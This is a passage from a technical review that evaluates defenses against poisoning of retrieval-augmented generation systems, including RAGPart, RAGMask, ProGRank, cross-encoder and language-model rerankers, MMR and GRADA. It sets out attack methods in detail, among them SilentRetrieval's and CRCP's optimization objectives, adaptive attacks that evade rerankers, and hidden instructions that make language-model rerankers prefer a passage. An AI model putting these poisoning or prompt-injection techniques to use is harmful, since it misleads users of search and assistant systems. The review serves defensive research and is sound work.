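The researchers describe these results as preserving utility, but ANCE's success rate on Natural Questions fell by two thirds with RAGPart. Even Multilingual E5, the strongest retriever, lost 18 points. The RAGMask column comes from runs labeled m = 1 and the hit rates from runs labeled m = 10, so the two tables may not describe the same system.

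RAGPart's benefit seems to come from averaging, not from adding a vote to it. In a test on FiQA, AdvRAGgen's hit rate was 95% without a defense. RAGPart with N = 5 and k = 3 cut it to 14%. With k = 5, each document has only one averaged vector, so there is no vote, yet the hit rate was 7% and clean success was the same, 60%. With k = 1, there is a vote but no averaging, and the hit rate was 15%. An operator might get most of the protection by storing one averaged vector per document, which adds no computation to search.

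Joining the fragments' text before embedding, by contrast, gave little protection against the attacks. With Contriever on FiQA, this design with a majority vote still returned HotFlip documents for 76% of queries, but its clean success was 52%, compared with RAGPart's 36%. Cutting documents into more fragments made RAGPart worse at ordinary retrieval. With k = 3, clean success fell from 60% with five fragments to 45% with ten and 26% with twenty. More fragments make the condition easier to satisfy, but few operators could accept that loss.

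RAGMask depends heavily on its threshold. These are the results on FiQA with m = 10, where clean success without a defense was 74%:

| Threshold δ | Clean success | AdvRAGgen hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 66% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 73% | 28% |
| 0.10 | 74% | 49% |
| 0.50 | 74% | 57% |

Recovering nearly all of the lost quality quadrupled the hit rate. In the last row, the threshold of 0.5 is so loose that RAGMask probably removed nothing, and the hit rate was 57% for every mask length tested. If RAGMask removed nothing, the hit rate should equal the undefended rate, but the researchers report that as 95%. If the undefended rate in this test was 57%, RAGMask's effect was smaller than it looks.

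### How ProGRank measures instability

*ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) leaves a passage's text intact and lowers the passage's score when it responds erratically to small disturbances. For each pair of query and passage, it runs the encoder R times, each time hiding about a tenth of the passage's tokens, switching off random parts of the network (dropout), or both. It then computes a gradient, written g below. Unlike HotFlip's gradient, g shows how the score would change if the weights of one small layer changed. ProGRank never changes those weights.

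The first signal measures whether the gradients agree. If ḡ is their average over the R runs, then

Rep = |ḡ| / √(average of |g|²)

and the penalty is P_rep = −log Rep. Identical gradients give Rep = 1 and no penalty. Gradients that point in different directions partly cancel in the average, which lowers Rep and raises the penalty.

The second signal, dispersion risk, measures how far individual runs stray from the average:

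deviation = |g − ḡ| / |ḡ|

stability = exp(−4 × deviation)

ProGRank takes the 10th percentile of stability over the runs, c, so that a few bad runs count heavily but a single one does not decide the result. With u = −log(c) / c, the penalty is

P_dr = 6u / (u + 6)

which can never exceed 6. The formulas also contain tiny constants to prevent division by zero.

A gate then determines how much of the penalty applies. ProGRank sorts the candidates by cosine similarity s and finds the score μ that separates roughly the top √n of n candidates from the rest. For 50 candidates, that is the top eight. The gate and the final score are

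w = 1 / (1 + exp(μ − s))

final score = s − w × (P_dr + P_rep)

The following invented example has four runs per passage and μ = 0.65. To keep the arithmetic short, each gradient is a single number.

| | Steady passage | Brittle passage |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 | 2, 2, 0, 0 |
| Similarity s | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| P_rep | 0.002 | 0.35 |
| P_dr | 0.54 | 5.84 |
| Gate w | 0.51 | 0.55 |
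| Final score | 0.42 | −2.55 |

The brittle passage ranks first before the penalties are applied and far behind afterward. The penalties are large compared with similarity scores, so stability can outweigh relevance among non-adversarial passages too. If the steady passage's gradients deviated by up to 20% instead of 10%, its final score would drop by about another 0.43.

The gate works mostly as a constant that halves the penalty. Yin and colleagues intend it to concentrate the penalty on high-scoring passages and apply almost none to the rest, but two cosine scores can differ by at most 2, so w always lies between 0.12 and 0.88 and will be near 0.5 for most passages. The version with the gate still did best in their comparison.

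Yin and colleagues explain the signals with a simple model. Part of a passage's gradient is steady, and another part, a, vanishes whenever a disturbance removes the features it depends on. If that happens with probability ρ, the average squared gradient exceeds the square of the average gradient by ρ(1 − ρ)|a|², which lowers Rep. They expect a to be large mainly in passages made by an optimizer, and don't claim that it is large in every poisoned passage.

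### What ProGRank achieved

The tests used 100 queries each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. For each query, Yin and colleagues combined 50 clean passages with all the poisoned passages for that query, so ProGRank reordered a few dozen candidates rather than searching a full collection. An operator could likewise run it on a shortlist from a first search, but Yin and colleagues leave that test to future work.

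The attacks were *PoisonedRAG*, LIAR-RAG and Joint-GCG. The last two optimize text against both the retriever and the language model. ProGRank lowered the poison hit rate on all three datasets, most of all on HotpotQA. On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, the top-50 rate fell to around 30%. Each pool had 50 clean passages, so for about 70% of queries every poisoned passage ranked below every clean one. These rates are averages over several settings and three retrievers (Contriever, DPR and BGE).

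Yin and colleagues chose ProGRank's settings on a fifth of the queries and evaluated answers on the rest. Three language models each answered the queries using the top five passages. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the response contained the attacker's answer but not the correct one, and a response as correct if it contained only the correct answer. They also ran an adaptive attack designed to evade ProGRank. The table gives averages over the three attack methods.

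| | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer attack success, no defense | 88.2% | 67.8% | 79.9% |
| Answer attack success, ProGRank | 1.1% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Answer attack success, ProGRank, adaptive attack | 3.0% | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| Correct answers, no defense | 0.9% | 16.5% | 8.1% |
| Correct answers, ProGRank | 39.0% | 38.2% | 44.7% |
| Correct answers, ProGRank, adaptive attack | 37.2% | 36.5% | 42.9% |

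The two MS MARCO averages for attack success against ProGRank don't match the results for the individual attacks, which are lower, but this doesn't change the overall conclusion.

ProGRank almost eliminated the attacker's answers, but most responses were still not correct. The instructions told the language models to reply "I don't know" when the passages lacked an answer, and a system that always did so would have an attack success rate of zero. On Natural Questions, GRADA, a reranker that compares candidates with one another, let slightly more attacks succeed (2.8%), but 56.7% of its answers were correct. ProGRank also took almost five seconds per query, and its effect on clean answers varied by dataset. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compares answers to the same question with and without poison and with and without a defense. It reports that existing defenses can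 introduce the attacker's answer where it did not appear before, and an overall success rate does not show this.

The adaptive result is encouraging, but Yin and colleagues measured only the answers in that test, so the poison hit rate under adaptive attack is unknown. The original attacks may also have been easy to recognize. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) points out that defenses can use PoisonedRAG's copied questions as a shortcut, which inflates their results. That study concerns filters that judge each passage separately. ProGRank doesn't look for copied questions specifically, but it might find a passage unstable because the passage's match to the query depends on one.

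GASLITE would be a more revealing test of ProGRank. It averages gradients over slightly altered copies of a passage, so it probably produces passages whose scores stay stable under small changes. Those passages should be the hardest for ProGRank to detect.

### Does poison depend on a few fragile words?

Retrieval of optimizer-generated text often depends on a few words that tend to fit their surroundings badly. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) describes a filter that selects the tokens with the greatest influence on the similarity score, masks them, and uses a language model to estimate each one's probability. The average probability was above 40% in clean documents and below 15% in poisoned ones.

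But a passage can depend on a few words and still survive random masking. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) built a black-box attack that puts a short trigger in front of malicious text. Across 11 benchmarks, a single poisoned document reached the top five for 28% of queries with a trigger of three tokens, 63% with five and 94% with ten. On FiQA, the researchers masked ten random tokens in each poisoned document, and the hit rate stayed at 100%. When they masked the trigger tokens instead, the hit rate fell noticeably.

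This experiment favors RAGMask's approach over random deletion, because RAGMask checks every stretch and should find a trigger that sits in one place. However, Chang and colleagues found that the trigger's tokens work anywhere in the document and are often ordinary words, the most common on FiQA being "business". If the tokens were scattered, masking any one stretch might not lower similarity enough to reach the threshold. ProGRank hides tokens at random, but it measures gradients rather than scores, so it could still detect a disturbance that leaves the passage's rank unchanged.

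Ordinary text can also depend on a few words for its similarity score. In an example from *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (2025), deleting "animal" or "fastest" from "Which animal is the fastest?" sharply reduces similarity, while deleting "is" or "the" barely changes it. RAGMask could therefore treat a relevant passage as suspicious if it names its subject only once, which may explain some of the method's drop in clean success.

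Splitting a document can also break up poison, which RAGPart relies on, but an attacker can prepare for it. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) cut poisoned documents into 128-character pieces and compared the best piece's similarity to the query with that of the whole document. For three earlier attacks, the best piece typically kept 30% to 34% of the similarity. The figure for PoisonedRAG is puzzling, because its black-box version starts with the question, and a 128-character piece would usually contain the whole question. They then built an attack that makes each piece relevant to the query on its own, and its best piece kept 81%. They did not test RAGPart, but this kind of poison breaks RAGPart's assumption that most fragments are clean.

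An attacker could target all three defenses with even less effort by repeating the query. If each of the five fragments contained a copy, all ten of RAGPart's mixes would contain poison, and no vector would have to be unusually long. RAGMask hides one stretch at a time, so the remaining copies could keep the similarity from dropping past the threshold. Hiding a tenth of the tokens would seldom damage every copy, so the passage should appear more stable under ProGRank. Chang and colleagues found that repeating malicious text does not stop it from being retrieved. Pathmanathan and colleagues' scattered HotFlip attack comes closest to testing this, but it optimized the tokens for the whole document, not for each fragment.

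## Do rerankers keep poisoned passages out?

Many search systems already use a second model, usually a cross-encoder, to rerank the retriever's results by relevance. Operators add this reranker to improve ordinary search, so any protection against poisoning is incidental. In tests, rerankers demoted most passages from older attacks. They were much less effective against fluent, on-topic passages, and attackers who also optimized against the reranker regained some of their lost effectiveness. Large language models can also serve as rerankers, but many follow instructions hidden in the passages they rank.

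### Why a second model can disagree with the first

A cross-encoder reads the query and passage together, so its score can depend on how each word of the query relates to each word of the passage. If someone asks when the Eiffel Tower opened, a date next to the word "opened" can raise the score. A string of optimized tokens can have a vector close to the query's without containing anything that answers the question.

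A poisoned passage may also fail against a reranker because the attacker tuned it to the retriever. The garbled passages that HotFlip produces rarely work even on another retriever, although fluent passages can transfer well. The attacker also can't aim the passage at the average of many query vectors, because a cross-encoder doesn't encode queries separately. It has to run on every pair of query and passage.

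In the following invented example, the retriever returns five candidates and the system keeps two.

| Candidate | Retriever score | Retriever rank | Cross-encoder score | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled poisoned passage | 1.9 | 1 | 0.04 | 5 |
| Date the tower opened to visitors | 1.4 | 2 | 0.97 | 1 |
| History of the 1889 World's Fair | 1.3 | 3 | 0.41 | 3 |
| Today's opening hours | 1.2 | 4 | 0.22 | 4 |
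| Completion of the tower | 1.1 | 5 | 0.78 | 2 |

The poisoned passage drops from first place to last and misses the cutoff. But a reranker can only reorder the passages the retriever returns. If four of the five candidates were poisoned, one of them would have to take second place, however low its score. In general, if m of J candidates are poisoned and the system keeps K, at least K − (J − m) of the kept passages are poisoned. If a system retrieves five passages and keeps all five, reranking changes only their order.

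A longer shortlist helps only if it adds passages that score higher than the poisoned passage. Irrelevant passages may score lower than a fluent false answer, and each extra candidate requires another run of the cross-encoder.

### Older attacks against a reranker

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, measured how much protection an ordinary reranker gives. Contriever retrieved 100 candidates per question and a small cross-encoder kept five. The researchers fine-tuned two cross-encoders, ELECTRA and MiniLM (a relative of the retriever with that name), on 1,000 other questions from each benchmark, with no poisoned examples. They then inserted five poisoned passages per question. These are the results on Natural Questions, with Llama 3 8B writing the answers:

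| Attack | Poisoned share of top 5, no reranker | With MiniLM | Answer attack success, no reranker | With MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question copied before a false text (PoisonedRAG) | 91.4% | 23.7% | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| Optimized prefix before a false text (PoisonedRAG, white-box) | 96.2% | 10.5% | 44.2% | 15.8% |
| Correct answer presented as outdated (CorruptRAG-AS) | 93.2% | 1.3% | 85.8% | 3.0% |
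| Fluent false text alone | 28.8% | 18.2% | 37.0% | 27.6% |

Unlike RAGPart and RAGMask, the rerankers improved results on clean data, raising the share of correct answers from 33.4% to 37.4% with MiniLM and to 41.4% with ELECTRA.

A reranker alone is probably less effective than the table suggests. Before reranking, Yang and colleagues appended the target question to every candidate, so a poisoned passage gained no advantage from containing a copy of it. An operator could do this for each incoming query with little extra computation, but most systems don't, and the comparison doesn't include a run without this step. Reranking weakened the fluent false text least, since that text didn't rely on a copied question.

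Yang and colleagues attribute the protection to the cross-encoder's ability to recognize incoherent passages, though they did not test this explanation. Fine-tuning may also have taught the rerankers what genuine passages in each benchmark look like.

### SilentRetrieval

A fluent attack is a harder test. Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, built one that starts from a genuine passage, the one the retriever already ranks first for the target query. The first stage edits it to maximize

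similarity to the query − 0.1 × max(0, perplexity − 50)

so the passage can change freely until its text becomes more surprising than about 95% of ordinary passages. Unlike HotFlip, this search tries replacements at three positions together, because changing a noun may require changing its adjective or verb too.

In the second stage, a language model adds a sentence in the passage's style that states the attacker's answer. Qian generates up to five such sentences and discards any that fail to imply the answer, stray from the subject or read unnaturally. The first-stage edits keep the passage retrievable after this addition. Without them, the passage with the added sentence reached the top ten for only 38.2% of queries.

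The full attack inserted one passage for each of 3,452 Natural Questions queries into a collection of 361,000 passages. With Contriever and no defense, the poisoned passage reached the top ten for 84.6% of queries. Its average perplexity was 32.4, close to the 28.4 of genuine passages. The same passages reached the top ten for 57% to 73% of queries on five other retrievers. Qian then added rerankers of three sizes, and combined the smallest with hybrid search, which uses BM25 scores alongside the embeddings:

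| Defense | Poison hit rate, top 10 | Answer attack success | Added time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 57.5% | – |
| MiniLM-L6 reranker, 22 million parameters | 73.2% | 46.8% | 120 ms |
| MiniLM-L12 reranker, 33 million | 68.9% | not reported | 180 ms |
| MonoT5 reranker, 220 million | 68.4% | not reported | 340 ms |
| Hybrid search and MiniLM-L6 | 67.3% | 41.5% | 120 ms for the reranker |

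Even the best of these defenses let the poisoned passage into the top ten for two thirds of queries. Most of its text comes from a relevant passage, so a high relevance score is mostly accurate. The false answer is in one sentence, which the reranker cannot check.

Increasing the reranker's size soon brought little further benefit. Going from 22 to 33 million parameters lowered the hit rate by 4.3 points and added 60 milliseconds, while going to 220 million lowered it by only another half point and added another 160 milliseconds. Hybrid search with the smallest reranker did slightly better than the largest reranker alone, but hybrid search without a reranker still left a hit rate of 79.2%. Qian does not report clean retrieval quality for any of these systems.

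Qian also ran an adaptive attack that adds the cross-encoder's score to the objective:

| Defense | Original attack, top 10 | Adaptive attack, top 10 | Time to craft a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 reranker | 73.2% | 79.4% | 15 → 42 minutes |
| Hybrid search and MiniLM-L6 | 67.3% | 71.6% | 15 → 51 minutes |

The attacker recovered just over half of the lost 11.4 points against the reranker alone. The attacker recovered about a quarter of the lost 17.3 points against the combination, even when also optimizing for keyword overlap. The passages remained fluent, with perplexities of about 35. The adaptive attack used the same family of reranker as the defense, and Qian did not test it against the larger rerankers.

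### Chunking and reranking together

Nie and colleagues compared two complete systems. One retrieved whole documents and passed them straight to a language model, while the other split documents into chunks, retrieved chunks and reranked them. The table shows answer attack success for each system on Natural Questions with GPT-4o.

| Attack | Whole documents, no reranker | Chunks and a reranker |
|---|---|---|
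| PoisonedRAG | 88.2% | 13.3% |
| The RAG Paradox, a black-box attack | 90.2% | 15.1% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.3% | 32.2% |
| CRCP, the researchers' own attack | 92.8% | 92.2% |

Results were similar with the other five language models and two benchmarks. In the second system, the three older attacks succeeded on 12% to 37% of queries, while CRCP succeeded on 89% to 96%.

Nie and colleagues changed chunking and reranking together, so their comparison doesn't show how much the reranker contributed. Since chunking alone cut the older attacks' similarity to the query by about two thirds, many poisoned chunks may never have reached the reranker.

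CRCP makes each part of a document work on its own. A language model drafts a passage that answers the target query falsely, and an optimizer then edits it to maximize

1.0 × retriever score + 2.0 × reranker score + 0.5 × coherence − 0.3 × boundary sensitivity

The coherence term rewards words whose contextual embeddings are close to the query's. Boundary sensitivity is the change in the retriever's score when a chunk boundary moves slightly. The optimizer averages over several ways of splitting the document into chunks because the attacker doesn't know which one the operator uses.

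When the objective included only the retriever score, the attack's success rate fell to 14.2%, about the same as PoisonedRAG's. Removing the reranker term lowered it to 55.8%. Nie and colleagues call the reranker term the most important, but in their results removing the coherence term lowered the success rate more, to 43.4%.

With Contriever, GPT-4o and 512-character chunks, CRCP succeeded on 90.8% of Natural Questions queries when the reranker was MonoT5 and 92.3% when it was BGE-Reranker-Base. Its success rates were lowest with 128-character chunks in a system that embeds the whole document before dividing it, which mixes some of the surrounding text into each chunk's vector. The rates there were still at least 70% with both rerankers.

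### Do attacks transfer between rerankers?

Both adaptive attacks assume that the attacker has a reranker like the operator's. Nie and colleagues write that CRCP transfers well between rerankers of the same type, but the table they cite compares versions of the objective, not rerankers. They also don't say which reranker they optimized against, so the similar results for MonoT5 and BGE are weak evidence of transfer.

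Yang and colleagues tested whether poisoned passages written without access to a reranker still rank highly after reranking. Their attack has a language model write a confident, encyclopedic paragraph that opens with the false answer, then puts the question in front of it. On Natural Questions, these paragraphs took 55.9% of the top five places after MiniLM reranked the results, more than twice PoisonedRAG's share.

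An optional second step uses the reranker's gradients and scores to change a few characters, about five per passage on Natural Questions. This raised the share to 84.2%, but the edits can be conspicuous. In one example, "Roman army in Europe" became "Roman rmy )is Europe". The researchers argue that perplexity filters would miss their attack, but they measured perplexity only on the unedited paragraphs.

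Yang and colleagues then edited passages for one reranker and tested them on the other. Comparing these results with those for the unedited passages separates the effect of the edits from the effect of the original wording. The table shows the share of the top five places that poisoned passages took.

| Benchmark and reranker | No edits | Edits made for the other reranker | Edits made for this reranker |
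|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, MiniLM | 55.9% | 57.2% | 84.2% |
| MS MARCO, MiniLM | 32.3% | 32.5% | 56.3% |
| MS MARCO, ELECTRA | 48.2% | 51.3% | 64.6% |
| HotpotQA, MiniLM | 81.8% | 81.5% | 88.8% |
| HotpotQA, ELECTRA | 77.8% | 77.0% | 82.1% |

The researchers conclude that the attack transfers strongly, but this is true only of its wording. The character edits add at most about three points on a reranker they weren't made for. An operator who fine-tunes a reranker and keeps the weights private may therefore avoid much of the harm from these edits. This is a guess, because none of these studies used a public reranker to attack a private, fine-tuned version of it. Keeping the weights private would not protect against the fluent paragraphs.

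How much a longer shortlist helped depended on the dataset. When Yang and colleagues raised the number of candidates from 40 to 100, the unedited passages' share of the top five on MS MARCO fell from 51.8% to 32.3%, and the edited passages' share fell from 72.4% to 56.3%. On HotpotQA, the edited passages' share fell only from 90.4% to 88.8%.

All of these attacks target known queries, so the studies don't show how well a reranker stops passages built to appear for many unknown queries. Losing the centroid shortcut should hurt the attacker most in that case. Other rerankers, such as ProGRank and GRADA, use different signals.

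### Language models as rerankers

A large language model can rerank passages without special training if its instructions describe the task. In pointwise reranking, the model scores one passage at a time. In pairwise reranking, it picks the more relevant of two passages, and in listwise reranking, it orders several at once. In setwise reranking, it repeatedly picks the best passage from a small group.

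The methods differ greatly in how many model calls they need. For 100 candidates, pointwise reranking takes 100 calls. Comparing every pair takes 4,950, although a sorting procedure can reduce this to several hundred (*ResRank*, 2026). Listwise methods usually work through the candidates in overlapping windows, since one call cannot reliably order them all (*How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?*, 2025). Windows of 20 that advance by 10 would need nine calls.

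Each listwise call is slow, however, because the model generates the whole ordering one identifier at a time. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) describes a faster method called First, which ranks all the candidates by the scores the model gives them when it generates the first identifier.

An attacker can write a passage that tells a language model reranker to prefer it. The model may follow this instruction because its prompt mixes the operator's instructions with the text of the passages. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this attack on several families of models in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*. In groups of four passages, GPT-4.1-mini chose the one with the hidden instruction at least 96% of the time, although it had preferred another before the instruction was added.

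They also measured the effect on complete rankings. For each TREC DL 2019 query, BM25 supplied 100 candidates, which the language models reranked setwise. The attack added an instruction to every irrelevant candidate. The last column averages four versions of the attack.

| Reranker | Clean nDCG@10 | nDCG@10 under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.550 | 0.249 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.673 | 0.406 |
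| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.746 | 0.193 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.729 | 0.144 |
| Flan-T5-XL, 3 billion | 0.695 | 0.700 |

BM25 alone scored 0.506, so most of these rerankers made the ranking worse under attack. Scores tended to drop more for the more capable models. The researchers acknowledge that a real attacker could seldom alter every irrelevant candidate, so the table shows an extreme case. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist the attack better.

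Flan-T5 was almost unaffected. Its encoder reads the whole prompt in both directions before a decoder writes the answer, while the other models process text only from left to right. Yin, Wang and colleagues suggest that this design, or the model's training, makes it less likely to follow instructions inside a passage. Its clean nDCG@10 is 0.05 lower than that of the best model in the table. It couldn't produce valid listwise rankings, so its resistance applies only to pairwise and setwise use.

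The researchers left out pointwise reranking, in which the model scores each passage in a separate prompt. A hidden instruction there could raise the score of its own passage but could not affect how the model judges the others. Small cross-encoders such as MiniLM output only a number and are not trained to follow instructions, so hidden instructions probably have little effect on them.

A second study by the same team followed altered texts through a whole system. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, edited product descriptions from Amazon so that a shopping assistant would recommend those products. Qwen3-8B reranked ten candidates listwise, and a second copy of the model recommended three of the top five.

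The reranker helped the attacker. The researchers first fixed the ten candidate products and attacked the one in last place. The reranker often moved this product up the list, which raised the share of queries for which the assistant recommended it by 16.5 points, averaged over seven attacks. Keeping only the top five candidates reduced this gain by 4.6 points. The gain from adding the reranker averaged 25.5 points for the four attacks that used hidden instructions or persuasive text written by a language model, but only 4.5 points for the three that optimized tokens by gradient, even though the researchers had tuned those three to Qwen3-8B itself.

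Retrieval removed more of the poisoned descriptions than the reranker did. When the researchers ran the search again after editing the descriptions, about a fifth of the edited products were no longer among the ten candidates, because the added text had weakened their match to the query. In the complete system, the gradient-based attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time.

Neither study tested language-model rerankers against PoisonedRAG, SilentRetrieval or CRCP, so the rerankers' resistance to ordinary false passages is unknown. A more capable model might recognize a false claim that a small cross-encoder would miss, but all four reranking methods instruct the model to judge relevance, and a false answer to the question is highly relevant.

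## Do diversity and deduplication rules keep poisoned passages out?

A cross-encoder scores each passage separately, so it can give high scores to five passages that all make the same false claim. Diversity and deduplication rules compare the retrieved passages with one another. Poisoned passages aimed at the same query often closely resemble each other, and a rule against near-duplicates should admit only one or two of them. This makes room for legitimate passages, but the poison hit rate stays the same if even one poisoned passage remains. Two defenses, GRADA and GuardRAG, are designed to remove every poisoned passage. Both worked well against older attacks, but they rely on similarity patterns that an attacker can change.

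### Removing duplicates

The simplest rule deletes exact copies. Zou and colleagues computed a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, for every passage in the poisoned collection and removed passages with matching hashes. Their black-box attack still produced the attacker's chosen answer just as often, at 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO. GPT-4 had written each false text separately, so the wording differed, and even a one-character difference gives a different hash.

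Comparing embeddings can catch looser copies. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, treat two passages as near-duplicates if their cosine similarity is at least 0.98, and keep the one that ranks higher. Their own measurements suggest that this threshold is too high to catch PoisonedRAG. The average distance between its black-box passages for the same query was 0.35 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. For vectors of length 1,

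cosine similarity = 1 − distance² / 2

so those distances correspond to similarities of about 0.93 to 0.94. A threshold of 0.9 would catch most of these passages, but the white-box version's passages have a similarity of only about 0.86 to 0.88. Honest passages averaged about 0.77 to 0.79, and those that state the same fact can be much closer.

Even perfect deduplication would leave one poisoned passage. In *GRADA*, Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025) inserted only one PoisonedRAG passage per question, reasoning that a clustering algorithm could merge any others. With no further defense, GPT-3.5 gave the false answer to 46.5–59.0% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

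Deduplication could also delete a genuine passage and keep a poisoned one. Qian's SilentRetrieval attack edits a copy of a genuine passage and adds a false sentence. If the copy ranks above the original and the rule treats the two as near-duplicates, the rule will delete the original.

### Maximal marginal relevance

The best-known diversity rule is maximal marginal relevance, or MMR (not to be confused with the quality measure MRR). LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular toolkits for building retrieval systems, include it as an option. MMR builds the result list one passage at a time. In the version that *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) uses, each round adds the passage d with the highest value of

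λ × sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) × max over s in S of sim(d, s)

where q is the query, S is the set of passages already chosen, and λ is the weight on relevance.

Take an invented query with three poisoned and three honest candidates, from which the system keeps three. Any two poisoned passages have a similarity of 0.95, any two honest ones 0.65, and a poisoned and an honest one 0.60. With λ = 0.7, the values are:

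| Passage | Similarity to query | Value in round 2 | Value in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned 1 | 0.90 | already chosen | already chosen |
| Poisoned 2 | 0.89 | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| Poisoned 3 | 0.88 | 0.331 | 0.331 |
| Honest 1 | 0.80 | **0.380** | already chosen |
| Honest 2 | 0.78 | 0.366 | **0.351** |
| Honest 3 | 0.74 | 0.338 | 0.323 |

Ranking by similarity alone would return all three poisoned passages. MMR returns one poisoned and two legitimate passages, although a fourth round would add a second poisoned one.

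For any λ above zero, MMR first picks the passage most similar to the query, because there are no earlier picks to compare it with. If that passage is poisoned, it stays in the results, and MMR cannot lower the poison hit rate for that query.

The most direct test so far, *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026), likewise reports that MMR left exposure to the poisoned passages unchanged. The result covers one configuration, but other settings of λ would not help wherever the poison ranks first. The study also tested an admission rule based on overlap, which suppressed exposure to poison containing the full query but lowered clean ranking quality by an amount that varied by dataset.

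MMR can even promote a lone poisoned passage. Zheng and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.82 among honest passages but only 0.35 between poisoned and honest ones. Suppose an honest passage already holds first place, and the next candidates are an honest passage with a query similarity of 0.75 and a poisoned one with 0.70. At those averages and λ = 0.7:

honest: 0.7 × 0.75 − 0.3 × 0.82 = 0.279

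poisoned: 0.7 × 0.70 − 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.385

The poisoned passage takes second place despite being less relevant, because it is unlike the passage above it.

### The cost of diversity on clean data

Diversity rules usually make ordinary retrieval worse unless the candidates contain many near-duplicates. Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Balance*, applied MMR to about 100 candidates per question on HotpotQA. The system kept five passages, and the language model Qwen3.8-27B wrote the answers.

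| Weight on relevance, λ | Recall@5 | Answers that match exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no diversity) | 74.8% | 50.8% |
| 0.9 | 74.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.7 | 69.2% | 47.6% |
| 0.5 | 55.6% | 41.6% |
| 0.3 | 45.3% | 36.4% |

At λ = 0.5, nDCG@10 fell from 0.641 to 0.529 on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, and from 0.417 to 0.296 on FiQA. On ArguAna it fell from 0.383 to 0.002. Brouillette and colleagues suggest that the useful passages all lie close to the query, so a rule that favors variety replaces them with related but unhelpful text. Diversifying after a cross-encoder did not help either. On HotpotQA, recall@5 fell from 89.6% with the cross-encoder alone to 84.6% with MMR at its best setting.

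The researchers then added copies of passages with their sentences shuffled. At the heaviest level of duplication, plain retrieval found 52.7% of the required evidence and MMR found 74.9%. MMR began to help when between 0.12% and 0.30% of candidate pairs had a similarity above 0.95. Among 100 candidates, five poisoned passages that similar to one another would make up 10 of the 4,950 pairs, or 0.20%, so an ordinary attack could push a clean set of candidates into this range.

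Brouillette and colleagues therefore propose switching MMR on only when the top results contain fewer distinct documents than the question needs. They estimate the number of distinct documents from the embeddings, so that five near-copies count as roughly one. This avoids most of the downside on clean data, but a question that needs only one piece of evidence never triggers the rule, so an attacker could fill the results for such a question with copies.

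Mild diversity can help when a question has many answers. Lu and Sidiropoulos (2026), in *Principled and Scalable Diversity-Aware Retrieval via Cardinality-Constrained Binary Quadratic Programming*, tested MMR on QAMPARI, a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists. With 25 passages, F1, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.182 without diversity to 0.186 at λ = 0.9, then fell to 0.133 at λ = 0.6. They note that Wikipedia contains little repetition, which limits the gain from diversity there. News archives and other repetitive collections might benefit more.

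### GRADA rewards passages that resemble each other

GRADA works on the opposite principle. Zheng and colleagues assume that honest passages about a question share content, while a poisoned passage resembles the query more than it resembles them. GRADA retrieves ten passages and gives each pair a link of strength

w(i, j) = max( sim(i, j) − 0.4 × [ sim(i, q) + sim(j, q) ], 0 )

The subtraction weakens the links of any passage that was retrieved because it closely matches the query. The best version measures similarity with BM25, but this example uses a scale from 0 to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. Two legitimate passages with a similarity of 0.82 to each other and 0.6 to the query have a link of 0.34. If a poisoned passage has a similarity of 0.9 to the query and 0.35 to a legitimate passage, the result is below zero, so the two passages have no link.

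GRADA then ranks the passages with a version of PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders designed for web pages. Each passage's score is

s(i) = 0.15 / n + 0.85 × Σ [ share of j's total link strength that goes to i ] × s(j)

where n is the number of candidates. A passage scores well if others with high scores have strong links to it. GRADA keeps the top five.

These results are for PoisonedRAG with GPT-3.5 and one poisoned passage per question. The last two columns show how often the answer exactly matched the correct one when there were no poisoned passages.

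| Benchmark | Answer attack success, no defense | GRADA | Correct on clean data, no defense | GRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 59.0% | 10.0% | 64.3% | 50.0% |
| Natural Questions | 55.7% | 3.0% | 58.6% | 62.0% |
| MS MARCO | 46.5% | 8.5% | 76.0% | 75.3% |

On MS MARCO, the poisoned passage stayed in the top five for 14 of 100 questions. The defense depends heavily on its penalty for matching the query. Without that penalty, attack success was 13.5% on Natural Questions and 45.0% on HotpotQA. The defense adds about 0.05 seconds per question.

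GRADA's assumption fails when legitimate passages have little in common. A HotpotQA question may need one article about a film and another about its director's birthplace, and the two may hardly overlap. This probably explains the loss of 14 points on clean data.

It also fails when poisoned passages support each other. With ten candidates, a poisoned passage with no links scores 0.15 / 10 = 0.015. If two poisoned passages have links only to each other, each one's score satisfies

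s = 0.015 + 0.85 × s

which gives s = 0.1, however weak the link between them. The other eight passages also average 0.1 if they all have links among themselves. A second poisoned passage can therefore lift the first from last place to around the middle, where it may reach the top five. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that GRADA weakens as the number of poisoned passages grows, and that it requires them to be a minority.

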